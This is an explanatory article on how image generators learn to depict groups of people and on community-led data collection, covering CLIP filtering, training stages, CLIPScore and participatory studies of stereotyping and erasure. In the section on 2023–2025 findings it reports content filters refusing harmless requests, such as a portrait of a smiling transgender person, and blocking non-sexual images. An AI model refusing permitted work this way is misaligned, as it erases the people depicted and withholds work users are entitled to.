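# Community-Centred Data Collection for Generative Image Models

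## How image generators learn to depict a group of people

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its developers train it on a very large number of pictures paired with text, most of them from the web. How the model can depict any group of people, such as nurses, Kenyans or people with dwarfism, depends on those pairs and on how the developers handle them. The people in the pictures have seldom had a part in creating the pairs or deciding how to handle them. Community-centred data collection is a proposal that the people depicted should decide what good depiction is, gather and describe the pictures, and control their use.

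### From a web page to a training pair

The photograph shows two smiling girls with vision impairments in school uniform, each using a digital braille device, with bulky braille books on the shelves behind them. It comes from a project that Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. A staff member of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments chose it as a good representation of the community. To him, it showed access to education, especially for girls, and the move from paper braille to digital books. He also thought it countered the stereotype that educating girls with vision impairments is pointless.

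In that project, the organisation chose the picture and gave its reasons. Ordinarily, a charity would simply have put it on its website.

Several parties already have different powers over the picture. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data subject (here the girls), the copyright owner (usually the photographer), the uploader (the charity) and the host of the site. The uploader decides whether the picture goes online, and the host sets the terms on which automated programs may copy it. The data subject may not know that the picture is online, let alone have agreed to it.

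Next, a web archive copies the page. The main one is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008. Dataset curators then search its archive for pictures that come with alt-text, a short description in the page's code. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B*, a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, in this way, and developers trained the well-known generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Screen-reading software also reads alt-text aloud to blind visitors. So when a picture shows a blind person, a description written to make the page accessible to blind people becomes the label from which a model learns what they look like. Alt-text is often missing or poor because many websites ignore the accessibility guidelines (*Who's in and who's out?*, 2024).

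A site host can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but Hong and colleagues note that the file has no legal force. They also note that CommonPool, a later public dataset of 12.8 billion pairs, draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to restrict crawling for AI. The file also belongs to the host, and the girls have no equivalent.

### CLIP and the first filter

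Much alt-text has little to do with its picture, so curators need a way to discard bad pairs by the billion. The standard tool has been CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that one can think of as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The usual measure of agreement between a picture's vector v and a text's vector c is the cosine of the angle between them:

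cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N combinations of an image with a text, but only N of these are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity for the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion wrong combinations. CLIP learns what a braille device is only through the associations that web captions happen to support.

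For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues removed every English pair with a cosine similarity below 0.28, and every other pair below 0.26. This rule discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The photograph of the two girls will therefore stay in the dataset only if CLIP connects such a scene strongly enough with the charity's words. The pair may well score too low. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP recognises objects made for blind people about 25 percentage points less accurately than other objects, with braille note-takers among the worst. If the pair scores below the threshold, it is removed, and the procedure has no step for telling the charity or the school.

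The dataset's curators chose the threshold, but they could hardly have looked at every image themselves. Nor could today's developers, who have added more filters. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists eight filters for its first stage alone, including a CLIP filter. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the developers of HunyuanImage 3.0 started with more than 10 billion images and kept less than half.

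### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from very many captioned images. Microsoft's Mage Team (2026) gives unusually full figures for this stage in *Mage-Flow*, a report on its fairly small generator. The team started with roughly 10 billion image-caption pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. It then trained the model in phases, with stricter automatic filters each time.

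| Stage | Pairs used | Minimum size in pixels | Watermark score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first | 1.2 billion | 256 × 256 | below 0.5 | 4.5 or more |
| Pre-training, second | 600 million | 512 × 512 | below 0.3 | 5.5 or more |
| Pre-training, third | 300 million | 1024 × 1024 | below 0.1 | 6.0 or more |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 1024 × 1024 | below 0.05 | 6.5 or more |

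The watermark score estimates how likely a picture is to carry a watermark, and the aesthetic score is an automatic rating of its looks. Suppose the charity's web copy measures 800 by 600 pixels. Its 480,000 pixels are enough for the second stage (262,144) but less than half the minimum for the third (1,048,576). The model would train on the picture of the two girls while it learns rough outlines but not while it learns fine detail, which is presumably when it learns the shape of a braille device. A logo across the corner or poor classroom light might exclude the picture sooner. None of these rules refers to disability or Kenya, but their effect on a given group depends on what kind of photographs of that group exist.

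The Mage Team also changed the words paired with the pictures, using an AI model that takes in pictures and produces text to write new captions for all retained images at several levels of detail. Such a caption might well mention two smiling girls, uniforms, a bookshelf and an electronic device. If the captioning model does not recognise the device, the caption will not include the word "braille", and the generator will learn nothing about that word from the picture. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), by contrast, the captioning model keeps information from the original web text where it rates that text as informative, so that a "Corgi Dog" does not become just a "dog". But the judgement is still automated, and the organisation's own account of why the picture matters was probably never in the alt-text.

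Developers also adjust how often each kind of content appears during training. The Mage Team added content that is scarce on the web. Its examples are long text, rare objects, uncommon attributes, structured layouts and under-represented styles, and do not include groups of people.

Then comes the learning itself. Software compresses the photograph into a block of numbers, z, and mixes it with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

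z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

The network receives the mixture and the caption and must output the direction from the noise back to the picture. When its output is off, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it does (Mage-Flow has about four billion). Across a billion pairs, these adjustments build a general connection between words and appearances. The model ordinarily stores no copy of the photograph of the two girls, although Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. Given words such as "blind student", the model tends to move the noise towards whatever accompanied such words most consistently in training. One photograph among 1.2 billion changes this tendency very little.

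### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. That set can still be large. The Mage Team fine-tuned on 150 million pairs, again picked by automatic score. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces pictures, an automatic evaluator scores them, and training favours those that score well. The team used about 20,000 prompts for this step, with 10,000 on rendering text, 4,000 on aesthetic quality and 6,000 on semantic understanding, but no separate category for how a group of people would like to look.

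People outside the company can also fine-tune a model if the developer has published its weights. Cost used to be the obstacle, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, from the paper *LoRA* (2021), avoids most of that cost by freezing the original weights and training only a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a large grid, or matrix, W. The method replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, together they hold 64,000, or 250 times fewer. For the language model GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Users of image generators have since adopted it widely.

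The difference between pre-training and fine-tuning matters a great deal to a community organisation. Thieme and colleagues think it is hard to repair a model's gaps through pre-training because it takes so much data and computing power, and because many advanced models are proprietary. They see more scope for small datasets in fine-tuning and other adjustments to a finished model. These adjustments still require someone who has access to the model's weights and is willing to make them.

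### From a prompt to a picture, and CLIPScore

When someone types "a blind student using a braille device", the system may first rewrite the request. The Qwen team, for instance, has a "prompt enhancer" for cases where the model can produce what the user wants but the wording of the prompt fails to bring it out. The model then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. Mage-Flow takes 20 steps, and its fastest version takes four. The prompt leaves nearly everything open, including the student's age, clothes and expression, the room, and what the device looks like. The model fills in these details from tendencies it acquired in training. The user can reject the result, but the two girls, or other blind students, will usually not know that anyone requested the image.

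Developers need to know whether such pictures are any good, and one common measure brings CLIP back. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed *CLIPScore* as a way to grade captions without a human-written caption for comparison. The formula is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

In practice, cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, LAION's cut-off of 0.28 would be 0.7. Developers of image generators use the measure in reverse, holding the text fixed and grading the picture.

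CLIPScore agreed with human judges better than earlier measures did on plain descriptions of photographs, but it did less well on news captions, which require knowledge of the context. Depicting a group of people seems closer to the second case. Thieme and colleagues report that CLIPScore and similar measures often give low scores to authentic pictures of assistive technology and high scores to wrong ones, such as a braille display shown as a sheet of paper. If a developer uses CLIP both to filter the training data and to grade the results, objects that CLIP handles badly can be filtered out without lowering the grade. Developers do have other checks, and the Qwen team also used extensive human evaluation, but human evaluators are not necessarily members of the group depicted.

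*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a later study from the same line of research as the Kenyan photograph, points out that most automatic measures assess fit with the prompt, realism or beauty, but not preferred representation. This term refers to how a community wishes to be portrayed in visual media. For blind people in Kenya, according to the study, it includes a correct braille display and blind students who have access to education and careers. An image that lacks both could still get a high CLIPScore.

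### The 2024 proposal

The proposal that gives this subject its shape appears in Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), *I don't see myself represented here at all*, a study of how people of different genders and nationalities experience Stable Diffusion's pictures of people like themselves. After reporting erasure, stereotyping and demeaning depictions, the authors set out principles for what they call harm-aware data practices. In substance these are:

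- Designers should use community-centred approaches to collecting data.
- Individuals should have agency in defining how image generators represent their identities.
- The design team should work closely with communities to anticipate the harm that a dataset could do once someone trains a model on it.
- Designers should find out how data from different communities intersect, and which representations are more prominent.
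- They should collect volumes of data "proportionate with community sizes".
- They should take care not to harm smaller communities that have minimal representation in datasets.
- They should work with several groups within a community, over different sessions, because members differ about what belonging means and what counts as harmful. This applies to small and very local groups too.
- Users and communities should be free not to take part. For some, the collection itself is dangerous: many transgender people do not feel safe recording their gender in official reports.
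- Those who do consent should have adequate opportunity to give consent and to withdraw it.
- Designers should give something back, and the community should define what a meaningful contribution is.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that the harms have roots in much more than faulty data, and that the formula "bias in, bias out" is far too simplistic. Their other recommendations therefore address the whole system. They advise developers to employ ethicists in the design team, give measures of harm the same standing as metrics such as CLIPScore, and monitor a model after release, ready to withdraw it. The photograph of the two girls supports their argument. Even if the Kenyan organisation had supplied it directly, with a caption in its own words, a developer running the process above could still have replaced the caption using a rewriting model, discarded the picture for a low aesthetic score, and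 then evaluated the result with a measure that does not reliably recognise a braille device.

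## Misrepresentation: being left out, stereotyped or demeaned

Misrepresentation is depiction that leaves a group out, stereotypes it, demeans it or gets it wrong. Researchers class it as a representational harm because the damage lies in how a picture portrays people, as when an image generator puts a blindfold on nearly every blind person. An allocational harm denies people resources or opportunities, as when hiring software rejects an applicant because she is blind. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, since an employer who sees enough pictures of blind people in blindfolds may come to expect less of blind applicants.

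Ghosh and colleagues do not treat every skew in a model's output as harmful. On their account, bias does harm when it carries unjust stereotypes about people. They work with five kinds of representational harm:

- Erasure is the absence of a group, or of the variety within it, from a model's outputs.
- Stereotyping is the repetition of an overgeneralised and often negative belief about a group.
- Disparagement suggests that a group deserves less respect than others.
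- Dehumanisation treats a group's members as less than human.
- Unequal quality of service means that the model works worse for some groups than for others.

The same pictures can cause several of these harms at once. Images of fifty Egyptians in front of pyramids stereotype Egyptians and also leave out those who work in offices. The list of harms is not fixed. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) treat unequal quality as a separate category and stress the extra work it makes for users. One of their participants, a man from the Rohingya minority of Myanmar, had tried almost every AI platform with very direct prompts and still could not get faces or objects that looked Rohingya.

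### What people reported from 2023 to 2025

In a 2024 study, Ghosh and colleagues took prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a person", varied the gender and the country or continent, and generated 50 images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

In late 2023 they recruited 133 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and showed them the 50 pictures of "a person". Each participant picked 20 and placed them in a diamond-shaped grid, with the picture closest to their expectations at the top and the least close at the bottom. The authors compared these rankings with a measure of how typical each picture was of the whole set. If v_i is the vector for picture i, its score is its average cosine similarity to the other 49:

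s_i = (1/49) Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over every other picture j

The scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The picture that participants most often put in the top two rows ranked only 40th of the 50 for typicality. Participants put the third most typical picture in the bottom two rows in 55 of the 74 diamonds that included it. So what Stable Diffusion typically produced for "a person" was fairly different from what these people expected. The rankings don't show why, and participants could presumably have put a picture at the bottom because it was odd or badly drawn.

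In interviews, 14 Stable Diffusion users looked at the pictures for two prompts that matched their gender and nationality. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with and called the result a country of "tall white guys with beards". An Egyptian woman thought the model was stuck in the age of the Pharaohs.

A man from an Indian city saw mostly rural people in the images. He thought this made sense, since most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected one or two images to show someone like himself, and none did.

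A woman from Bangladesh saw no women among the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". She found the pictures of "a woman from Bangladesh" pretty accurate, but nobody in those 50 pictures looked like her. She belongs to an Indigenous community that is "small but we're there", as she put it, and that has had to fight for representation.

For one Venezuelan participant, the problem was sexualisation. Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces images it judges too sexual with a black square. The filter blocked 8 of the 50 images for the prompt "a woman from Venezuela", which asks for nothing sexual, and some of the women in the remaining pictures wore no clothes. The participant spent the first few minutes of the ranking task "too mad to talk". Ghosh and colleagues count this sexualisation as dehumanisation. Their example of disparagement comes from nonbinary participants, one of whom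 called the figures in the pictures "women-lite". The similarity scores are consistent with that description, as pictures of nonbinary people scored between 0.64 and 0.78 against pictures of women but only between 0.38 and 0.46 against pictures of men.

The scores support another of the study's claims less well. The Venezuelan participant said that the women all had the same nose, and the authors cite scores of 0.62 to 0.79 within that set as confirmation that the model makes people look alike. But those scores are slightly lower than the ones for "a person", so they do not show that the images of Venezuelan women were more uniform than those of people in general. The study also interviewed only one or two people per country, which is too few to show how common any of these reactions is, and its authors decline to treat anyone as a spokesperson for a culture.

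Other studies of the period, using different methods, found similar problems for other groups. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) ran 231 prompts containing gender-identity terms through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and six annotators labelled 984 of the images. They marked nudity in 12% of the images for trans terms and 14% for "two-spirit", an Indigenous North American identity, both significantly higher than for words such as "man" and "woman". Filters did not solve the problem. Stable Diffusion still produced pornographic images, while DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a portrait of a smiling transgender person stroking a dog, though it accepted the same request for an unspecified man or woman. Such a filter removes harmless pictures of a group along with some of the demeaning ones, which adds to the group's erasure. The non-cisgender people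 whom Ungless and colleagues surveyed widely rejected simple content rules and asked for community involvement, curated training data and the ability to customise the model.

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, worked with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, each of whom attended two 90-minute focus groups. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts, from which the researchers made a set of 120 and generated images with four models. The participants described three failures: the models did not recognise some cultural subjects, fell back on the dominant culture within the region, and repeated an outsider's clichés. The second failure matters particularly for small communities, because they may be crowded out by a larger neighbour's culture rather than by the West's.

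*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who kept seeing the same reductive depictions of disability. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of the 17 stereotypes from those groups under four headings: pitiful people, superhuman people, scenes of medicine or death, and assistive devices that the model draws wrongly or shows more prominently than the person. An automated follow-up to the focus groups, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), found that the best-known stereotype, the wheelchair, appeared in nearly 100% of the images for "a person with a disability".

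The study by Kiden and colleagues is the broadest of these, with 59 people from 19 countries. The team first held three workshops with 34 participants on how to judge such images. Then team members and people from the same cultures rated 312 Gemini pictures of eight countries, on themes such as breakfasts and birthday parties. They judged nearly 75% of the pictures stereotypical, and about half of those demeaning. Mexican raters traced some decorations to the Pixar film *Coco*, and pictures of Irish birthday parties showed leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Each country had only a few raters, so the national figures are rough.

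### Image models in 2026

Image generators have improved a great deal since Stable Diffusion 2.1, and one of their old defaults has partly gone. Earlier research found that they usually depicted "a person" as a light-skinned man. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial models in late January 2026, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He gave each model four neutral prompts, 400 times each, and used software to classify the 3,200 faces. Gemini depicted "a person" as a woman 99% of the time.

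| Prompt | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Men, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| a person | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| an individual | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| someone | 0.5% | 27.5% |

This is not much of a repair, because Gemini has swapped one default for another, and GPT Image 1.5 switches from nearly all men to mostly women when the wording changes in a way few users would think important. The default to white people has hardly changed. The software classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures. Automatic racial classification is crude, and Gemini's range of skin tones was wider than GPT's, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a result this lopsided. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image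 Generators*, compared three other models with public population data, using prompts that varied the place, the occupation or the surname. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied.

The wheelchair has also survived. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 images with 17 models, including FLUX.2, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT-Image-1-mini. In every model, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person predominantly produced wheelchairs. Blind people often wore blindfolds or sunglasses. The authors also compared how often each kind of person appeared with and without a disability in the prompt:

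R = (share of the pictures with the disability term) / (share of the pictures without it)

Older white women appeared almost twenty times as often in pictures for the term "mobility impaired" as in the ordinary pictures (R = 19.62), while young Asian men appeared a tenth as often (R = 0.10). Disability becomes more common with age, so some tilt towards older people would be accurate, but age does not explain the tilt towards white people.

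Lichtenberg and colleagues found a possible reason why such pictures persist. The groups of images dominated by wheelchairs had the least variety but the highest CLIPScores, a common measure of how well a picture matches its text. A developer who selects images that match the prompt may therefore be selecting for the stereotype. A weakness of the study is that its measurements come from CLIP and another AI model, and no disabled people rated the images.

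Users cannot easily correct misrepresentation themselves. Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025), in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, asked 21 people with varied experience of disability and ill health to write and edit their own prompts, and found that rewording them was largely ineffective.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), the largest participatory study of 2026, used red teaming, which means deliberately looking for failures. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Over 12 weeks, more than 500 students wrote prompts drawn from their own surroundings, saw up to 12 images for each from models such as Stable Diffusion, Imagen and MUSE, and submitted the images they considered harmful. This produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

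Many of the examples are substitutions. The goddess Saraswati holds a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional string instrument. Indian snacks appear as burgers and French fries. When a student in Ghana asked for "an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning a member of the Ewe people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Some stereotypes ignored differences within a country. The prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian weddings, and a religious Indian was always shown as a Hindu. Participants also reported dirt and poverty in ordinary street scenes, sometimes even when the prompt suggested wealth or education.

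Rastogi and colleagues add a category missing from the usual safety lists. They call it normative dissonance, and it covers images that break a local norm the developers probably never considered. In one example, a man in Ghana waves with his left hand, which people there frown upon. In another, an Indian child greets an elder with a handshake, where the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet.

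Participants submitted only failures, so the dataset cannot be used to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether such errors have become rarer. There is even less evidence on sexualised images. Balestri's software found a face in all 3,200 pictures, so the filters evidently replaced none with a black square, but he did not test prompts like "a woman from Venezuela".

### Accurate and still resented

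Many of the failures above are simple errors, such as showing Saraswati playing the guitar, and accuracy is the obvious standard for judging them. Qadri's participants applied this standard to subjects with a canonical appearance, such as the politician Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore. They did not ask for the same precision with "a South Asian family", because South Asian families look and live in many ways.

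Accuracy can also apply to a whole set of pictures, by comparing the people in it with a real population, as Mucher and colleagues do. An outsider can check the result, and it does not depend on which members of a group the researchers happened to ask. The comparison also guards against careless correction. Kiden and colleagues recall that an effort to enforce diversity once led Gemini to produce racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

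The accuracy standard would give the man from urban India more than he requested. If a third of Indians live in cities, a proportionate set of 50 pictures would contain about 17 city dwellers, and he would have settled for one or two. Each of his pictures was accurate for many Indians, but the set as a whole was not. Matching population shares does very little for the Indigenous woman from Bangladesh, since a proportionate set of 50 could easily contain nobody from so small a community. Accurate objects and dress would help her people a great deal, but only when someone asks for pictures of them by name.

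Proportions also have to be compared with a reference population, which someone must choose. Images of "a doctor" could mirror today's doctors or the public they treat, in one country or worldwide. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses "bias" only for a measured disparity and holds that a study of fairness must also state an ideal. The choice of reference population makes little difference to Balestri's result, which is far from the make-up of both the United States and the world, but in closer cases it can determine whether the images are judged representative.

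Qadri and colleagues go further and deny that a neutral standard exists. Drawing on media theory, they hold that "there are no 'true' representations", because every picture is a product of social and ideological processes. An image from the workshops of Kiden and colleagues illustrates their point. When asked for children in a Congolese village engaging with technology, Gemini drew them in an orderly group. A South African participant thought the picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British participant objected that the children looked regimented compared with those the model drew when the prompt named no place, who were at leisure in a museum. The picture reminded her of ones that aid organisations used to circulate. Both participants could be right, and facts about Congolese villages would not settle the disagreement, because her complaint is about the picture's effect alongside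 all the others like it.

Resentment also depends on who controls how a country is portrayed. The Swiss raters found every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, since the pictures resembled the idealised country that Switzerland itself advertises to tourists. The Ugandan raters found 60% of theirs demeaning. They saw grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and one rater feared that such pictures would keep tourists away. Irish raters who lived abroad minded the frequent pints of Guinness more than those in Ireland did, because they connected them with slights they had experienced as foreigners.

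Preference also has problems as a standard, one of which is that members of a group disagree. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each national group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The Pakistani raters averaged 0.53, the South Koreans 0.01 and the Nigerians −0.06. A woman found one picture of "a person in Nigeria" demeaning, while two men did not.

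Some preferences also conflict with other people's need to recognise the subject. Mack and colleagues asked 103 people to rate pictures for an imagined presentation about disability. The raters wanted the subjects to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype for that reason. Yet many disabled people would show no sign of disability in an accurate photograph. Cognitive disabilities usually cannot be seen, and they are the most common kind among American adults, according to figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues cite.

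It seems most sensible to use accuracy to rule pictures out and preference to choose among those that remain. The braille display must be depicted accurately, but the people depicted have the better claim to decide whether the student using it is in a village school or a city office. Developers must still decide which of those people to ask. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably reflect the urban upper classes, and the participants of Rastogi and colleagues were all university students. Such people have good reason to be tired of pictures of rural poverty, but a developer who replaced every village with a city on their advice would leave out the rural majority. The man from urban India was content to see that majority in 48 of his 50 pictures.

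## Community: who belongs and who may speak for it

A developer who wants to know how blind Kenyans want to be depicted cannot ask all of them, and those who answer may disagree. The value of their answers depends partly on what the developer means by "the community". The word has three meanings in research on image generators, and each supports a different claim about a dataset.

### Three meanings of "community"

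In the broadest sense, a community is everyone who shares a trait, such as all Nigerians or all people with dwarfism. Ghosh and colleagues need this sense when they ask for volumes of data "proportionate with community sizes". It suits claims about numbers. For example, a developer can check whether a dataset contains the same share of older people as the population does. Claims about preferences are much harder to support. To say what people with dwarfism want, a developer would need a representative sample of them from around the world, and they may not share a preference. Thieme and colleagues point out that blind people in Kenya and in the United States use different assistive devices and may want to show the world different things.

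"Community" can also mean a few individuals who share an identity and whom researchers consult as experts on their own lives. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) consulted 10 blind and low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, participants judged pictures of objects from their own culture, such as a guide cane or a Keralan racing boat, and listed what a good picture must show. They knew things outsiders often don't. When the researchers had an AI model write a checklist for a braille notetaker, the checklist required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences among accurate pictures. Notetakers come with either an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the blind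 participants preferred to see the braille one, partly because it fits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

A dataset of this kind can show that certain knowledgeable people agreed on certain features. Johnson and colleagues do not treat their participants as representatives, and they warn that such a small convenience sample cannot support claims about a whole community. The participants disagreed among themselves on 33% of the workshop pictures.

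People can easily mistake one member of a community for its representative. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, discuss an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia whose colleagues went on treating his opinions as the Indigenous perspective, even though he kept telling them to ask Aboriginal people themselves. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* mentions a similar case, in which everyone else in a room treats the only Black person there as speaking for all Black people.

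The third meaning is the bounded community, the membership of an organisation. Thieme and colleagues chose it for their disability project, working with three non-profit organisations: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature and one in the United States for people with dwarfism. An organisation has members, ways of reaching them and some procedure for settling disputes, so it can adopt a position, which the world's blind people as a whole cannot do. Researchers can then claim that the dataset shows how a particular organisation, after a particular consultation, wanted its community to look. This claim is much narrower than "this is how blind Kenyans wish to look", but outsiders can check it and members can contest it.

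A community defined by an organisation can include people without the disability and exclude people who have it. The Kenyan blindness organisation counts sighted teachers and students as part of its community, and one picture it chose shows a technician repairing braille machines. The US organisation's members are mostly families, including many people of average height. Its community may therefore include a father of average height but not a woman with dwarfism who never joined.

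### Two organisations of people with dwarfism

The two dwarfism organisations, one in Kenya and one in the US, differed in how they wanted to be represented, despite their shared trait. The Kenyan community lead, the person who gathered members' views and decided on the organisation's behalf, preferred the term "people of short stature", while the US lead preferred "people with dwarfism". The US organisation emphasised family, celebration and friendship, while the Kenyan one focused on education as a way to participate more fully in life. Both chose work as a theme, but the US lead wanted to show people doing everyday jobs, some of them remotely. The Kenyan lead stressed professional achievement and leadership, and gave examples that included a politician, bartenders and tea pickers.

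The Kenyan and US organisations also understood diversity differently. The Kenyan organisation took it to mean 42 tribes, with their own languages, dress and artefacts, while the US organisation took it to mean ages, races, kinds of family and about 400 types of dwarfism. Each had to fill a Community Library with about 400 photographs. An even split would give each tribe nine or ten photographs but each type of dwarfism only one. Many of the types look alike, so the US lead did not need to show them all, but she had to weigh common body types against rare ones. She was satisfied with the final library but wished it had more of the rarer types.

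A single "dwarfism" dataset would have needed one name and one set of themes. The US organisation has over 7,500 members and the Kenyan one over 600, so the American choices would probably have prevailed. Treating the two as separate communities gave the Kenyan organisation a library of the same size and its own vocabulary, a considerable gain for a small group. However, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, which built on the libraries, used the same 40 test prompts for both organisations. The research team wrote these prompts, and most of them use the word "dwarfism".

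### Whom the consultations missed

Each lead drafted a set of themes, then consulted members about them. Thieme and colleagues recorded who took part, who did not, and how much the themes changed as a result.

| Organisation | Members or reach | People consulted about the themes | Absent groups | Change to themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | Over 3,000 learners | 16, in a full-day workshop | Rural members, younger children and students | High |
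| Short stature, Kenya | Over 600 members | 57, in individual and group interviews | Elderly members | Medium |
| Dwarfism, US | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director and the young adults coordinator | Low |

The Kenyan blindness organisation exists to help children and young adults succeed in education, but no students came to its workshop. The 16 participants were younger adults from Nairobi in formal employment. Some of them feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving such pictures out would marginalise rural members, who were not at the workshop. The lead thought that rural images might harm the organisation's long-term goals, but that imposing the urban view might limit rural people "in terms of their own identity". He proposed to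 consult rural members and to hold another workshop if the two sides still disagreed.

He then made field trips to urban and rural schools, and more than 50 members helped produce and review photographs. On the rural visits he met blind farmers. "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm", he said later, although he had worked for the organisation for three years. He added farming to the library, which ended up with 13 farming pictures.

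The urban members' fear was reasonable because image generators often fill African scenes with huts and poverty. But a picture of a blind farmer at work also contradicts the belief that blind people cannot earn a living. The workshop had treated the rural setting as the problem, and it was rural people who showed that it need not be one.

The US organisation consulted only its office-holders, and its themes changed least. This may be because the lead already understood the members well, or because board members and committee chairs tend to think alike, but three organisations are too few to tell. Ghosh and colleagues recommend repeated sessions with different groups. The Kenyan blindness organisation came closest to this, but only on its second attempt.

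### Extension, evidence and authority

Once an organisation has settled its themes, someone has to judge whether AI-generated pictures fit them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what standing such a person has in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators compare or rate a language model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers the annotators favour. The same question arises for pictures, for example when an annotator gives a low score to a picture of a blind student that the developers like.

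On the extension model, the annotator stands in for the developers, who have no time to rate everything themselves. The annotator should judge as the developers would, and the developers may overrule the score. OpenAI's early work on RLHF fits this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for annotation work if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

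On the evidence model, a score is information about something independent of the developers, either a fact, such as whether a braille display could work, or a community's preferences. For facts, developers should choose annotators who know the subject. For preferences, they can recruit a representative pool or find someone who is unusually good at telling what the community thinks. Ignoring a low score would be irrational, but developers can weigh it against other evidence.

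On the authority model, the score gives the developers a reason to change the system because of who the annotators are, even if the developers find it unpersuasive, much as a legislature's decision binds people who voted against it. Coyne describes such annotators as a "mini-legislature".

These differences affect how developers should handle disagreement. If annotators are judging a matter of fact, agreement between them is reassuring, and an outlier has probably made a mistake. If they represent a divided population, developers should expect disagreement. Removing outliers or averaging them away then loses minority preferences, which Coyne calls majoritarian collapse.

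### One rater for a whole community

In the disability project, only each organisation's lead rated its pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* defends this choice with Coyne's authority model, arguing that the leads had earned the authority to rate on their members' behalf by first spending months building consensus among them.

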